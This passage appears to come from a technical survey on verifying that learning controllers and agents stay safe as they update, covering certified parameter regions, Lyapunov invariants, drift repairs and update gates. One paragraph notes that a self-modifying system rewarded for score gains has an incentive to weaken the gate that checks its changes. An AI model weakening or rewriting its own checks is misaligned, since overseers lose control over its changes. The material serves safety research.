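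The program must also be able to list every critical state, which is easy on a grid but impossible in a continuous space. One could divide a continuous space into small cells and pass each cell through the network as an interval, but this loosens the bounds, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of measurements.

Each weight has less room to move in a large network. If a unit has 1,000 inputs of size 1, changing every weight by 0.001 in the same direction changes its total by 1. Ordinary training rarely does this, but a certificate for the box must cover it. Errors in the early layers then grow as they pass through the later ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks the early layers can become effectively frozen, with nearly all the remaining freedom in the last layers. In principle, their method can be applied to a model of any size, but for both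 the image network ResNet18 and the language models, they certified only the final classifier.

There may also be no good policy in the box. Sometimes the box is too small, and calculating tighter bounds would help. In other cases the tasks conflict. Suppose the old task forbids moving right from a certain square, the only route to the new goal goes right from that square, and the agent's observations don't reveal which task it faces. Then no policy can be safe on the old task and solve the new one.

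### Regions that move with the learner

A developer who still has the data or the list of critical states can compute a new box when the learner reaches the edge of the old one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this with stored examples from earlier tasks. If the network's accuracy on the current task was too low, they computed a new box around its latest weights and continued training inside it. This improved results considerably on the harder digit tasks. The guarantee remains valid because every box has its own certificate and the learner is always in one of them. SafeAdapt could do the same without storing past experience, because a rule generates its list of critical states.

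*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) computes a new region at every update and does not pass intervals through the network. Its specification is g(θ) ≤ 0 for some function g that one can measure but not differentiate. The method assumes that g is smooth, with a curvature of at most ℓ, so that for a change Δ in the parameters

g(θ + Δ) ≤ g(θ) + ∇g(θ) · Δ + (ℓ/2)‖Δ‖²

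The slope ∇g is unknown, so the method measures g after a few trial changes. Suppose g is now −0.5, ℓ is 2, and a trial change of length 0.1 raises g to −0.45. The slope contributes between 0.04 and 0.06 to this rise. If the learner makes a change c times as large in the same direction, g is at most −0.5 + 0.06c + 0.01c². This stays below 0 for c up to about 4.7, so the method would shorten any longer step. The method requires much less computation than certifying a box, but its guarantee depends on the assumed value of ℓ, which is hard to know for a neural network. If that value is too low, the method can allow an unsafe step.

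A program can also use a certified region without restricting the learner. In *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, Wei and Liu (2021) verify an interval neural network, in which every weight is a small interval around its current value. The proof applies to the real weights as long as they stay within their intervals, so after each update the program only has to check whether any weight has left its interval. If one has, the program builds and verifies a new interval network around the current weights.

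Their main test used a network that predicts a person's movements for a robot working nearby. It had 100 units in each hidden layer and kept learning for 100 time steps. The specification limited the speeds and accelerations it could predict. To verify it, the program split the possible inputs into 250 parts and analysed each separately. Coverage is the share of inputs for which it found a proof:

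| Method | Time per step | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Verify from scratch | 11.55 seconds | 93.70% |
| Reuse the division of the inputs | 3.90 seconds | 93.67% |
| Also use an interval network | 0.43 seconds | 93.14% |

The intervals extended five times as far as the largest change in a single update, so each proof held for at least five updates. Wider intervals would make the proofs hold for longer, but they would loosen the bounds and reduce coverage. While one interval network is in use, the program can prepare the next in the background. Wei and Liu show that enough parallel processes can always have the next network ready before the weights leave the current intervals, if the change in each weight per update has a known limit.

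This method does not restrict the values the weights can take during learning, so it gives no long-term guarantee. The weights may reach values for which the program finds no proof, and Wei and Liu would then stop the system until someone repairs the network. Projection avoids these interruptions but prevents the network from learning some of what it otherwise could. Wei and Liu's program also found no proof for about 6 per cent of inputs, even when it verified the network from scratch.

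## Proving an invariant over states and parameters together

A certified region can contain only safe policies, because the proof must cover the learner using any of them in any state. Some learners are safe even though they pass through dangerous policies, because they use them only briefly or only in states where they do no harm. Proving that such a learner is safe requires a joint invariant, a set of (state, parameters) pairs that no step of the coupled system can leave. If the corridor robot switches policy only at position 1, then {(1, A), (2, A), (1, B)} is a joint invariant, although no safe set of positions is invariant under both of its policies.

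Proofs of this kind are standard in adaptive control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers that tune their own parameters while they run. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to autopilots of the 1950s. An early learning rule followed the gradient of the error and could become unstable when the adjustments lagged behind the measurements. Engineers then began to choose learning rules for which they could prove stability.

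### A learner that starts with an unstable policy

Let x be a machine's distance from its target, and let a prime mark a rate of change over time. The machine, its policy and its learning rule are

x′ = ax + u, u = −kx, k′ = γx²

The controller has no access to the value of a. If a is positive, the machine moves away from the target when left alone. The policy pushes it back in proportion to its displacement x from the target. The policy's only parameter is the gain k, which rises whenever the machine is off target. The resulting dynamics are x′ = (a − k)x, so a frozen policy brings the machine to the target only if k is greater than a.

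For the joint proof, define

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2γ)

Its rate of change is

V′ = x · x′ + (k − a − 1) · k′/γ = (a − k)x² + (k − a − 1)x² = −x²

V never increases along any run, so for any number c the set of pairs (x, k) with V ≤ c is invariant. V also grows with distance from the desired point, so both x and k stay bounded. A function with these two properties is called a Lyapunov function. Because V falls at the rate x² and cannot fall below 0, x goes to 0. The unknown a cancels out, so the proof works for every value of a.

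Suppose a = 1, γ = 1, x(0) = 1 and k(0) = 0, with time in seconds. If learning stopped at the start, x would grow as eᵗ and pass 100 in under five seconds. In the learning run, x² + (k − 1)² has the rate of change 2(1 − k)x² + 2(k − 1)x² = 0, so it keeps its initial value of 2. The run follows a circle:

| Time | k | x | If learning stopped now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | x would diverge |
| 0.62 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | x would stay where it is |
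| 1 | 1.69 | 1.23 | x would go to 0 |
| 2 | 2.36 | 0.40 | x would go to 0 |
| Limit | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 | 0 | x would stay at 0 |

A bound on x alone can't prove this run safe, because the run includes the policy k = 0, under which x grows from 1 without limit. The circle works because it rules out the combination of a low gain and a large x. But the proof holds only while the learner keeps updating. If an operator pauses the updates in the first 0.62 seconds, x grows without limit.

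The choice of invariant matters too. Suppose the specification requires x to stay below 2. The level set of V through the starting point is x² + (k − 2)² ≤ 5, which allows x to reach √5 ≈ 2.24, so it proves nothing. The disc x² + (k − 1)² ≤ 2 limits x to 1.41 and settles the question. For other values of a that are at least k(0), x peaks at

√(x(0)² + (a − k(0))²/γ)

The verifier therefore needs only an upper bound on a. With these starting values, the specification holds for every a below √3 ≈ 1.73, and a larger γ lowers the peak.

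The scheme depends on knowing the direction in which the control acts. *Funnel control* (2023) states that the scheme stabilises every first-order linear system in which the control acts in the positive direction. If the direction were reversed, each rise in k would drive the machine away faster. Annaswamy and Fradkov give the same kind of proof for linear systems with many state variables, where V is the squared tracking error plus the squared distance between the current parameters and ideal ones. This proof requires that ideal parameters exist and that the designer knows the sign of the control's effect.

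The proof does not automatically carry over to digital learners, which update in steps. If a program applied the same equations in steps of one second, the next x would be (2 − k)x and the next k would be k + x². From (1, 0), the pair (x, k) would move to (2, 1), (2, 5), (−6, 9) and (42, 45). Discrete-time schemes avoid such jumps by dividing each update by a term that grows with the size of the measurements. For linear systems without noise, Annaswamy and Fradkov report a proof that the output stays bounded and its error goes to zero, under conditions that include a known delay. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (2026) constructs nonlinear systems that no learning rule can stabilize. Whatever the controller does, some fixed value of the unknown parameter and some sequence of disturbances send the state to infinity.

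### How a small disturbance breaks the proof

Adding a constant push d to the machine gives x′ = (a − k)x + d. Then V′ = −x² + dx, which is positive whenever x lies between 0 and d, whatever the value of k. The level sets are no longer invariant, and k grows without limit, because it could level off only if x went to 0, and at x = 0 the push moves the machine away.

Once k is large, x stays close to d/(k − a), so k′ ≈ γd²/(k − a)². Solving this gives

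k − a ≈ (3γd²t)^(1/3)

In the idealised machine, this growth is harmless and even brings x closer to 0. But real machines respond with a delay, which makes a high gain overcorrect. Suppose the control signal passes through two stages that each lag by 0.1 seconds. With a = 1, a standard stability test shows that a frozen policy keeps the machine stable only for k between 1 and 16.2. A disturbance of 0.1 pushes the gain past the upper limit after about 33 hours, and until then the machine appears to keep improving.

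*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that the leading schemes of the time had this weakness. The simulated plant looked like a first-order system but also had two fast, well-damped modes that the design ignored. With a constant command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t, the output seemed to settle into a steady oscillation while one gain drifted until the loop became unstable. A smaller disturbance only delayed the failure, by a time inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, as in the example above.

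Rohrs and colleagues also found a faster way to destabilise the system. At a frequency of 16.1 radians per second, the extra modes delayed the response by half a cycle, so the corrections reinforced the error. A command containing a sine wave at that frequency destabilised the system, while a similar one at 8 radians per second did not. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. The stability proofs were valid, but they assumed that there were no disturbances and that the designer knew the plant's structure exactly.

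### Three repairs and their costs

The usual repairs change the learning rule so that V decreases outside some bounded set of states and parameters. A large enough level set is then invariant again. The table shows where the example settles with a = 1, γ = 1 and d = 0.1:

| Repair | Learning rule | Final k | Final x |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | k′ = x² | No limit | Unstable once k passes 16.2 |
| Projection | k′ = x², but k stops at 10 | 10 | 0.011 |
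| Dead zone | k′ = x² if x is more than 0.05 from 0, otherwise k′ = 0 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Leakage | k′ = x² − 0.01k | 1.75 | 0.13 |

Projection limits the parameters, as it does for a certified box, but here the permitted range from 0 to 10 includes unstable policies. The designer has to know in advance a limit that is high enough for the task and low enough for the unmodelled dynamics. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) found that projection stopped the drift in experiments with a rocket's pressure control, but that no well-defined procedure exists for choosing the limit. The paper suggests observing how far the parameters move in trial runs without projection, which gives an estimate but not a proof. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that, for linear systems whose full state the controller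 can measure, a form of projection also protects against unmodelled dynamics, wherever the system starts.

A dead zone stops learning when the error is small enough that a disturbance could have caused it. This reduces accuracy, since nothing pushes x below the threshold, and the threshold has to suit the disturbance. In the example, the threshold is 0.05 and k rises to a + d/0.05 = 3. With a threshold of 0.005, k would rise toward 21, and the machine would become unstable before k got there. If the controller includes a neural network, the right threshold also depends on the network's approximation error, which *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) notes may be unknown. *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation* (2023) used quadcopter simulations to compare an adaptive autopilot without a dead zone to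 three that had one. All four followed the trajectory about equally well, and better than a fixed autopilot, but without the dead zone the gains drifted and the pitch oscillated rapidly.

Leakage constantly pulls the parameters back towards 0, like weight decay in machine learning. It doesn't require a known limit on the parameters or the disturbance, but it makes the learner forget what it has learned when the error is small. Without any disturbance, x in the example shrinks almost to 0 while k leaks away. Once k is well below 1, the machine becomes unstable, and about three and a half minutes into the run x bursts back to roughly 0.7. Smaller bursts follow, and x settles at √(0.01a) = 0.1 instead of 0. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) criticises leakage for its poor behaviour before x settles and for a final error that depends on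 the unknown parameter. A variant makes the leak proportional to the error, so the leak fades as the error does.

One can also keep the learning rule unchanged and vary the command signal enough to determine the parameters. This protects the learner only while the signal remains informative, and it requires deliberately disturbing the machine.

### Policies that switch

Many learners jump between policies instead of adjusting a gain smoothly. The simplest guarantee for them is a common Lyapunov function, a function of the state that decreases under every policy the learner might use. Its sublevel sets are then invariant whatever the learning rule does, even if an adversary picks the policy at every moment.

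For linear systems x′ = Aᵢx, where x is now a list of numbers and each policy i gives a matrix Aᵢ, the usual candidate is xᵀPx. A solver looks for a positive definite matrix P such that

PAᵢ + AᵢᵀP is negative definite for every i

If P passes this test for several matrices, it passes for every weighted average of them. A verifier can therefore certify a box of gains for a linear policy by checking the box's corners, provided the gains enter the matrix linearly. The number of corners doubles with each added gain, so 20 gains give about a million. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, warn that the standard solvers become less effective as the number of systems grows.

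Failing to find a common Lyapunov function does not show that a system is unstable. Lin and Antsaklis give the example of a damped spring whose stiffness switches between 0.06 and 1.94. It has no common Lyapunov function of the form xᵀPx, yet a function pieced together from several quadratic ones proves that it is stable under any switching. In theory, every linear system that is stable under arbitrary switching has a common Lyapunov function with flat-sided level sets, but those sets may have very many sides. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007), in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, cite NP-hardness and undecidability results for the general problem.

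If no common function exists, limiting the rate of switching may be enough. Nakamura and colleagues set a minimum time between switches, called the dwell time. An average limit also works. It permits at most N₀ + t/τ switches in the first t steps, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for short bursts. For the earlier controllers with κ = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the distance after N switches is at most 4^(N+1) · 0.5ᵗ times its initial value. With τ = 3 and N₀ = 3, this is at most 256 · 0.79ᵗ, so the system still converges. Without the allowance for bursts, the factor would be 4 instead of 256, which matters if the specification forbids large excursions.

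Whether a switch is safe often depends more on the state than on the time. Lin and Antsaklis describe a method that gives each policy i its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ and allows a switch from i to j only at states where Vⱼ is no larger than Vᵢ. The state-policy pairs (x, i) with Vᵢ(x) ≤ c then form a joint invariant.

### Invariants for sets of neural networks

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, search for invariants that hold for a whole set of network weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over each weight and draws new weights whenever it acts. Since some rare draw will usually be unsafe, they allow only draws within a distance ε of each weight's mean. They look for a set of safe states that is invariant under all permitted weights. The weights may change at every step, so the proof also covers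 a learner that updates them during a run, as long as each weight stays within ε of its original mean.

A second neural network represents the invariant as the set of states where its output is at least 0. After each round of training, a solver looks for a state inside the set and permitted weights that together lead outside it. If it finds a counterexample, the second network trains on it and the solver tries again. The solver also looks for starting states outside the set and unsafe states inside it. The invariant counts as proved only when all three searches find no counterexample.

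The experiments used policies with 16 hidden units. The table shows the largest ε that the method verified, in standard deviations of the weights, and the time it took:

| Task | First layer fixed | All layers random |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2 (760 seconds) | 0.5 (96 seconds) |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 (40 seconds) | 1.5 (877 seconds) |
| Collision avoidance | 2 (154 seconds) | 1.5 (225 seconds) |

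Without retraining on counterexamples, the method succeeded in only one of the six cases, with ε = 0.2. The results in the table also relied on simulated runs to give the second network a good first guess. Without these runs, the method found no invariant for collision avoidance.

Lechner and colleagues sketch how an agent could use this to explore safely. The agent finds a safe ε for its current policy, collects experience with weights drawn from the box, takes a gradient step and projects the new means back into the box. Then it computes a new box around them and repeats. They report no learning runs with this procedure. The new invariant must contain all the starting states but need not contain the agent's current state, so the agent should adopt a new box only between runs, or after checking that its current state lies inside the new invariant.

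The method also requires a single set of states that works for every policy in the box. It could not verify the adaptive controller above with a box that includes k = 0, because that policy is unstable by itself.

### Finding and checking larger invariants

Most later methods learn a certificate quickly and verify it afterwards. One such certificate is a barrier function, a function of the state whose sign separates an invariant set from the unsafe states. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), learning makes it possible to build certificates for systems with many state variables, but these guarantee nothing until they are verified. Even a small violation of a certificate's conditions can allow the system to leave the set.

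*Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) starts from an imperfect learned barrier and uses network-verification tools to look for a part of its safe set that is invariant. The algorithm is sound but may find nothing, and it assumes that a neural network describes the system's dynamics exactly. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) reduces the work by checking the certificate at run time, only over the region the system is about to enter. It doesn't need access to the controller, so the controller could keep learning, but checking the next region doesn't verify later ones.

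Other methods give guarantees that hold only with high probability. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains a certificate on recorded runs and bounds the probability that the certificate fails on a new run. When a learner changes its policy, it also changes which runs are likely, so a bound from old runs may no longer apply. *Neural Barriers* (2026) bounds, with a chosen probability, the error of a model that learns online, so that the controller can allow for that error.

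The certificate itself may have to change after deployment, for example when the system meets a new obstacle. The method in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the old certificate and policy wherever nothing has changed and first tries to repair the certificate near the obstacle. If that fails, it updates the policy and certificate together, and as a last resort it retrains them locally.

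None of these methods searches for a general invariant over a network's states and weights together. Even Lechner and colleagues' pendulum policy has 65 weights, so adding the pendulum's angle and speed would make the search 67-dimensional. They avoid this by defining the invariant over only the two state variables and letting the solver choose the weights. Their largest task has three state variables.

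Adaptive control can handle many more parameters because it uses a formula for V instead of searching for one. The formula works when the parameters enter the equations linearly, as the weights of a network's output layer do. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that very few proofs exist for controllers that also adjust the hidden layers. A developer can keep the proof by freezing the hidden layers, but the learner can then only recombine features it already has. Anything those features cannot represent acts as a lasting disturbance, so the learning rule still needs projection, a dead zone or leakage.

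## Checking each update before it takes effect

A developer who can't work out in advance which policies a learner will reach can still check each update before it takes effect. The learner proposes new parameters, a verifier checks the policy they define, and the agent keeps its old policy unless the new one passes. If the first policy also passes, then every policy the agent ever installs has passed. This method needs a new check for every update, unlike certifying a region of parameters once in advance, but it doesn't confine the learner to one region.

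This argument by induction does not use the reachable set. The learning rule can be any program, even one that simulates a Turing machine, because the verifier only has to check one frozen policy at a time. The check must be sound, but it need not be complete. If it rejects a safe policy or runs out of time, the learner loses a useful update, but the agent stays as safe as it was.

For the delivery robot, the gate accepts the first update, to θ = 0.30. It rejects the second, to θ = 0.35, because that would exceed the permitted crash risk, so θ stays at 0.30. Projection would have let θ reach 1/3, because it shortens a step that goes too far instead of rejecting the whole step.

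The check only has to run before new parameters reach the deployed agent. A developer can train a copy for thousands of gradient steps, let it pass through unsafe parameters on the way, and submit only the result for checking. This makes slow checks practical, though the deployed agent is then updated less often and in larger steps.

### Changes that cannot break a property

Some updates need no check. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) studies agents whose plans are finite automata. Each plan has a finite set of states, a list of permitted actions for each state, and transitions that depend on the latest actions of the agent and its partners. The agent learns by making small edits to its plan.

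Gordon's running example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. A far rover collects samples and hands them to an intermediate rover, which delivers them to the lander, which transmits data to Earth. One property is that the intermediate rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting. Another is that whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives. Gordon proved which edits to a single plan preserve properties of these two kinds:

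| Edit | "Never" properties | "Eventually" properties |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an action or a transition | Preserved | Preserved |
| Redirect a transition back to the state it started from | Preserved | May fail |
| Redirect it to a state the plan could already enter from there | Preserved | May fail |
| Add an action, or a transition to a new state | May fail | May fail |

Removing an action is safe because the edited plan permits only sequences of actions that the old plan already permitted, and all of those had the property. If the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete "transmit" from its plan without verifying the property again. But a plan that permits nothing satisfies every property, so the learner also has to check that the plan is still useful. Redirecting a transition can break an "eventually" property by creating a loop in which the agent may stay forever, never reaching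 the required response.

The results for redirected transitions no longer hold when each agent edits its own plan. Suppose the lander used to switch from transmitting to receiving while the intermediate rover picked up samples, and an edit now keeps the lander transmitting. The rover still moves to its delivering state, so at the next step it can deliver during a transmission. This breaks the first property, even though the edit added no new action to the lander's plan. Removing actions is still safe with many agents.

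For edits without a guarantee, Gordon rechecked only what comes after the changed transition. The experiments combined three random 45-state plans into a joint plan of 91,125 states. After a change to one agent's plan, rebuilding the joint plan and checking a "never" property from scratch took about 0.40 seconds, while the incremental method took less than 0.002 seconds. For "eventually" properties, the time fell from 0.77 seconds to 0.09.

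The largest speed-up, about half a billion times, was for edits that add an action to an existing transition when the property is of the "eventually" kind. Gordon's test checks only that transition. If the old actions there could serve as the required response, the new action must also be a response and must never trigger the need for another. The test took about 6 microseconds, while the full check took 48 minutes. However, the full check was slow largely because it listed every violation, on average more than 12,000 of them, while the fast test only approves an edit or flags it. At this size, half of the fast test's answers were false alarms, but the test is quick enough that an agent can simply try another edit.

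### Updating the proof together with the model

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses models with continuous speeds and distances, which Gordon's automata lack. Each model combines differential equations for the physical world with a control program that determines which actions are allowed. A verification-preserving model update takes such a model and a machine-checkable proof of its safety, and returns a changed model with a changed proof. One update inserts a measured braking force, another adds a disturbance, and a third makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. Each update also changes the control program's safety margins to match.

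Developers use these updates at design time to build a set of candidate models. During operation, the learner takes only actions that are safe in every remaining candidate, and it drops a candidate when an observation contradicts it. For example, a car that brakes at B metres per second squared from speed v needs v²/(2B) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, candidates with B = 4, 6 and 8 require 50, 33 and 25 metres. At first, the car must stay more than 50 metres from an obstacle. If a test shows that B is 8, the learner drops the other two candidates and 25 metres is enough.

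The safety proof is again by induction and assumes that one candidate model is accurate. No observation can contradict that model, so the learner never drops it, and every action the learner takes is safe according to it. If no candidate were accurate, for example because the true value of B was 3, the car would need 67 metres to stop and could crash on its first hard stop, before any observation had exposed the error.

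Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration. The method had no crashes in 1,000 training runs, while an earlier method of theirs had 204. This result supports the theorem, but the implementation is not verified because they translated the monitors into Python by hand.

### Reusing a proof after the weights change

An update to a neural network usually changes many weights at once, so a verifier can't check only the part that changed. It can still reuse the structure of the old proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces a tool for this called IVAN.

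Complete verifiers for networks mostly work by splitting cases. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the output for the whole input region. If the bound is too loose to settle the question, the verifier picks one unit and considers the inputs that activate it separately from those that don't. Within each case the unit behaves linearly, which tightens the bound, and the finished proof is a tree of these cases.

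The same splits tend to work after an update, so IVAN starts from the old tree. In an example with four units, the original proof required computing nine bounds. A verifier that reuses the tree computes the five at its leaves, and IVAN reduces this to three by also removing splits that had helped little. If a leaf no longer passes, the verifier splits it further, so the method remains complete.

IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its best speedup was 43 times. At the lower average, a one-hour check would take 25 minutes, which is acceptable for a nightly update but not for a learner that changes every second. Wei and Liu's interval networks suit small, frequent updates better because they need no new proof until a weight leaves its interval. IVAN also checks only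 individual steps, so a policy that passes could still crash after many steps.

If a candidate fails, the developer can discard it, train it further or repair it. Retraining may fix one fault and cause another, and blocking the last action before a crash often comes too late. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the failed proof to find an earlier point at which a different action would have kept the system safe. Its controllers divide the state space into finitely many cells with one action each, so a repair can change the action in some cells and leave the rest unchanged. The procedure always terminates, and any repair it certifies is sound. It repaired controllers for cruise control, docking and driving, but it doesn't apply directly to ordinary networks.

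### Gates based on tests

When no proof is available, a developer can run the old and new policies many times and compare the results. Such a test can pass a bad update by chance, and the risk grows with the number of bad updates tested. If each bad update has a 5 per cent chance of passing, there is about an even chance that at least one of 14 will pass.

The remedy is to make the tests stricter as their number grows. To keep the total risk below δ, the developer allows test number t an error probability of

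αₜ = 6δ / (π²t²)

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these probabilities add up to at most δ, however many tests there are. The guarantee holds even if the learner uses earlier results to choose its next proposal, as long as every test uses fresh data.

*When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) examines the drawbacks of checking each update before it takes effect. A robot learns one task after another. Each new policy must do better on the current task, and its success rate on each old task may fall by at most 5 percentage points. The test runs the new policy and the one it would replace from the same starting conditions and records whether each succeeds.

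They compared two ways of turning these results into a guarantee. The first applies Hoeffding's inequality, using only the fact that the difference within a pair lies between −1 and 1. The second counts how often the two policies' results differ. If the new policy were more than 5 points worse, the results would differ in more than 5 per cent of pairs, and the chance of seeing no difference in 117 pairs would be below 0.95¹¹⁷ ≈ 0.0025.

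The table shows how many pairs each old task requires if the new policy behaves exactly like the old one there, with δ = 0.05 and three comparisons per update. Ma and Wu give the first row, and the others follow from their formulas:

| Test number | Permitted error αₜ | Pairs with Hoeffding's inequality | Pairs when counting differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 4,229 | 117 |
| 10 | 0.00030 | 7,913 | 207 |
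| 100 | 0.0000030 | 11,597 | 297 |

The shrinking budget adds fairly little work, since the hundredth test needs less than three times as many pairs as the first. The choice of method affects the number of runs far more. If every comparison uses the same number of pairs, checking the first update takes 25,374 runs with Hoeffding's inequality and 702 if we count differences instead. Proving the improvement on the current task can take more runs.

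Ma and Wu then simulated a robot that pushes objects, with eight updates in each of 32 repetitions, or 256 updates in total. The Hoeffding gate accepted none of them with either 2,000 or 20,000 test runs per update. The gate that counts differences accepted 81 with 2,000 runs and 229 with 20,000. Neither gate accepted an update that broke the rules, but an agent using the Hoeffding gate would not have learned anything.

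In a second experiment, the gate's decisions also determined what the robot learned from next. Each gate again had 2,000 test runs per update. An opportunity is a round in which at least one candidate update met the requirements, and all figures are percentages, except that forgetting is in percentage points:

| How the robot updates | Updates installed | Opportunities missed | Final success | Forgetting |
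|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 100 | 31.4 | 0 |
| Always, training only on the new task | 100 | 99.4 | 28.1 | 79.9 |
| Always, also training on stored old examples | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Hoeffding gate | 0 | 100 | 31.4 | 0 |
| Gate that counts differences | 37.1 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 0 |

Training on old examples without any gate gave the best result. About 6 per cent of its updates broke the rules, but only by improving performance on the current task too little. The simulation made this easy because each task is a single push, the robot knows which task it faces, and it can adjust to one task without affecting the others. The experiment therefore doesn't show that gates are unnecessary, but a developer should count the improvements a gate blocks as well as the harm it prevents.

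It also matters which earlier policy each update is compared with. If every new policy only has to score no more than 0.05 below the original one, the success rate on a task can rise from 0.30 to 0.90 and then fall to 0.26. The last policy passes, although the robot has forgotten almost everything it learned. Comparing each policy with the one just before it doesn't prevent large losses either, because ten losses of 0.05 in a row would take 0.90 down to 0.40. Ma and Wu compare each new policy with a reference policy, which they replace only when a test shows that the new one is at least as good. The reference then never gets worse, and an accepted policy is never more than 0.05 below it.

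All this assumes that test conditions match those in use. A learned simulator would make it easy to run many tests, but fresh random runs cannot correct its errors. In another of Ma and Wu's experiments, the success rate in an inaccurate simulator was about 41 percentage points above the true rate, with or without fresh runs. Testing for rare disasters also takes many runs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy crashes on fewer than one trip in a million, a developer needs about three million trips without a crash.

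### Limiting what the learner can become

A learner that modifies itself may change more than its weights. It may add features, tools or whole new components, and each addition can look like an improvement on the data available. To keep the capacity of everything such a system can reach bounded, as their theorem on learning requires, Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. The system accepts a change only if

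1. the error on a separate validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ, and
2. the new set of possible predictors lies inside a larger family that the developer fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

Here ε is a margin chosen so that, with high probability, no predictor in the family has a validation error more than ε away from its true error. With ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, the system accepts an update to a predictor with a validation error of 0.20 only if the update lowers that error to 0.15 or less. The true error was then at least 0.18 before the update and is at most 0.17 after it, so it has fallen by at least τ. Because every accepted update lowers the true error by at least this much, a system that starts with a true error of 0.30 can accept at most 20 updates if the best predictor in the family has a true error of 0.10.

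Unlike Ma and Wu's gates, this one can reuse the same validation data for every update without a shrinking budget, because ε covers every predictor in the family at once. However, ε grows with the family's capacity, roughly as √(K/n) for n validation examples, and the developer must choose the family and the margins before looking at the validation data.

Limiting the capacity of each version of the system separately isn't enough, because a system that can move through infinitely many versions may be able to fit any data, even if each version has only one possible predictor and therefore no capacity. The rule also assumes, as the theorem does, that the data distribution never changes. It limits only the average error, so a single disastrous mistake remains possible.

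Wang and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails if the system can rewrite the gate. A system that accepts any change that improves its score would have an incentive to weaken the gate, because the gate blocks some of its changes. The gate therefore has to stay fixed, or someone outside the system has to enforce it, or every change to it has to pass an equally strict test. They do not claim to have solved this problem.

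For medical devices, the outside checker is a regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under its final guidance on software that uses AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application. Other changes may still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). In effect, the FDA approves the process for checking updates instead of each update. This is less strict than the FAA's approach to learned systems, in which every new version must pass safety assurance before use. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is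 not legally enforceable.

### Consistent rules and safe rules

Some developers of agents built on language models write the safety policy as explicit rules that a program can check. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that allows or blocks each of an agent's actions. For example, one rule blocks the agent from sending confidential data to anyone outside the organisation. When the guardrail makes a mistake, a language model proposes new or changed rules. A verifier then accepts a rule set only if every rule is well formed and no two rules give opposite decisions on the same event.

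This check tests only consistency, so a rule set whose only rule is "allow everything" would pass. Evidence about safety comes from other parts of VEPA, which compare candidate rule sets on past cases and let a rule take effect only after enough feedback has supported it. Later feedback can suspend the rule. In tests on three benchmarks, VEPA classified events covered by its rules more accurately than guardrails that rely on a language model's judgement. But a language model still translates free text into the categories the rules use. If it labels a confidential file as public, the rule about confidential data doesn't apply, and the verifier cannot detect the error.

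In *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision*, Garrone (2026) tested a similar process on a simulated inventory controller. After diagnosing a failure, the procedure applies one of a few predefined edits, such as adding a rule or changing a rule's priority, and runs the edited controller on new simulations. One edit repaired erratic ordering that began when Garrone removed a smoothing rule. The procedure rejected edits that helped but violated other limits, and no single edit could repair failures caused by a lack of resources. The new simulations give evidence that a repair works but don't prove it.

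### Switching, missing requirements and memory

A gate that checks each policy only from the usual starting state would approve both of the corridor robot's policies, even though the robot ends up in the pit if it alternates between them.

The gate can prevent this by checking each candidate policy from the robot's current position. At position 2, policy B would move the robot back and forth between 2 and 3 forever, so the gate allows the switch to B. At position 3, policy A would move the robot into the pit, so the gate blocks the switch to A, and B takes the robot back to 2. If the robot can move during the check, the verifier has to cover every position the robot could reach before the check ends. A simpler solution is to install updates only between runs.

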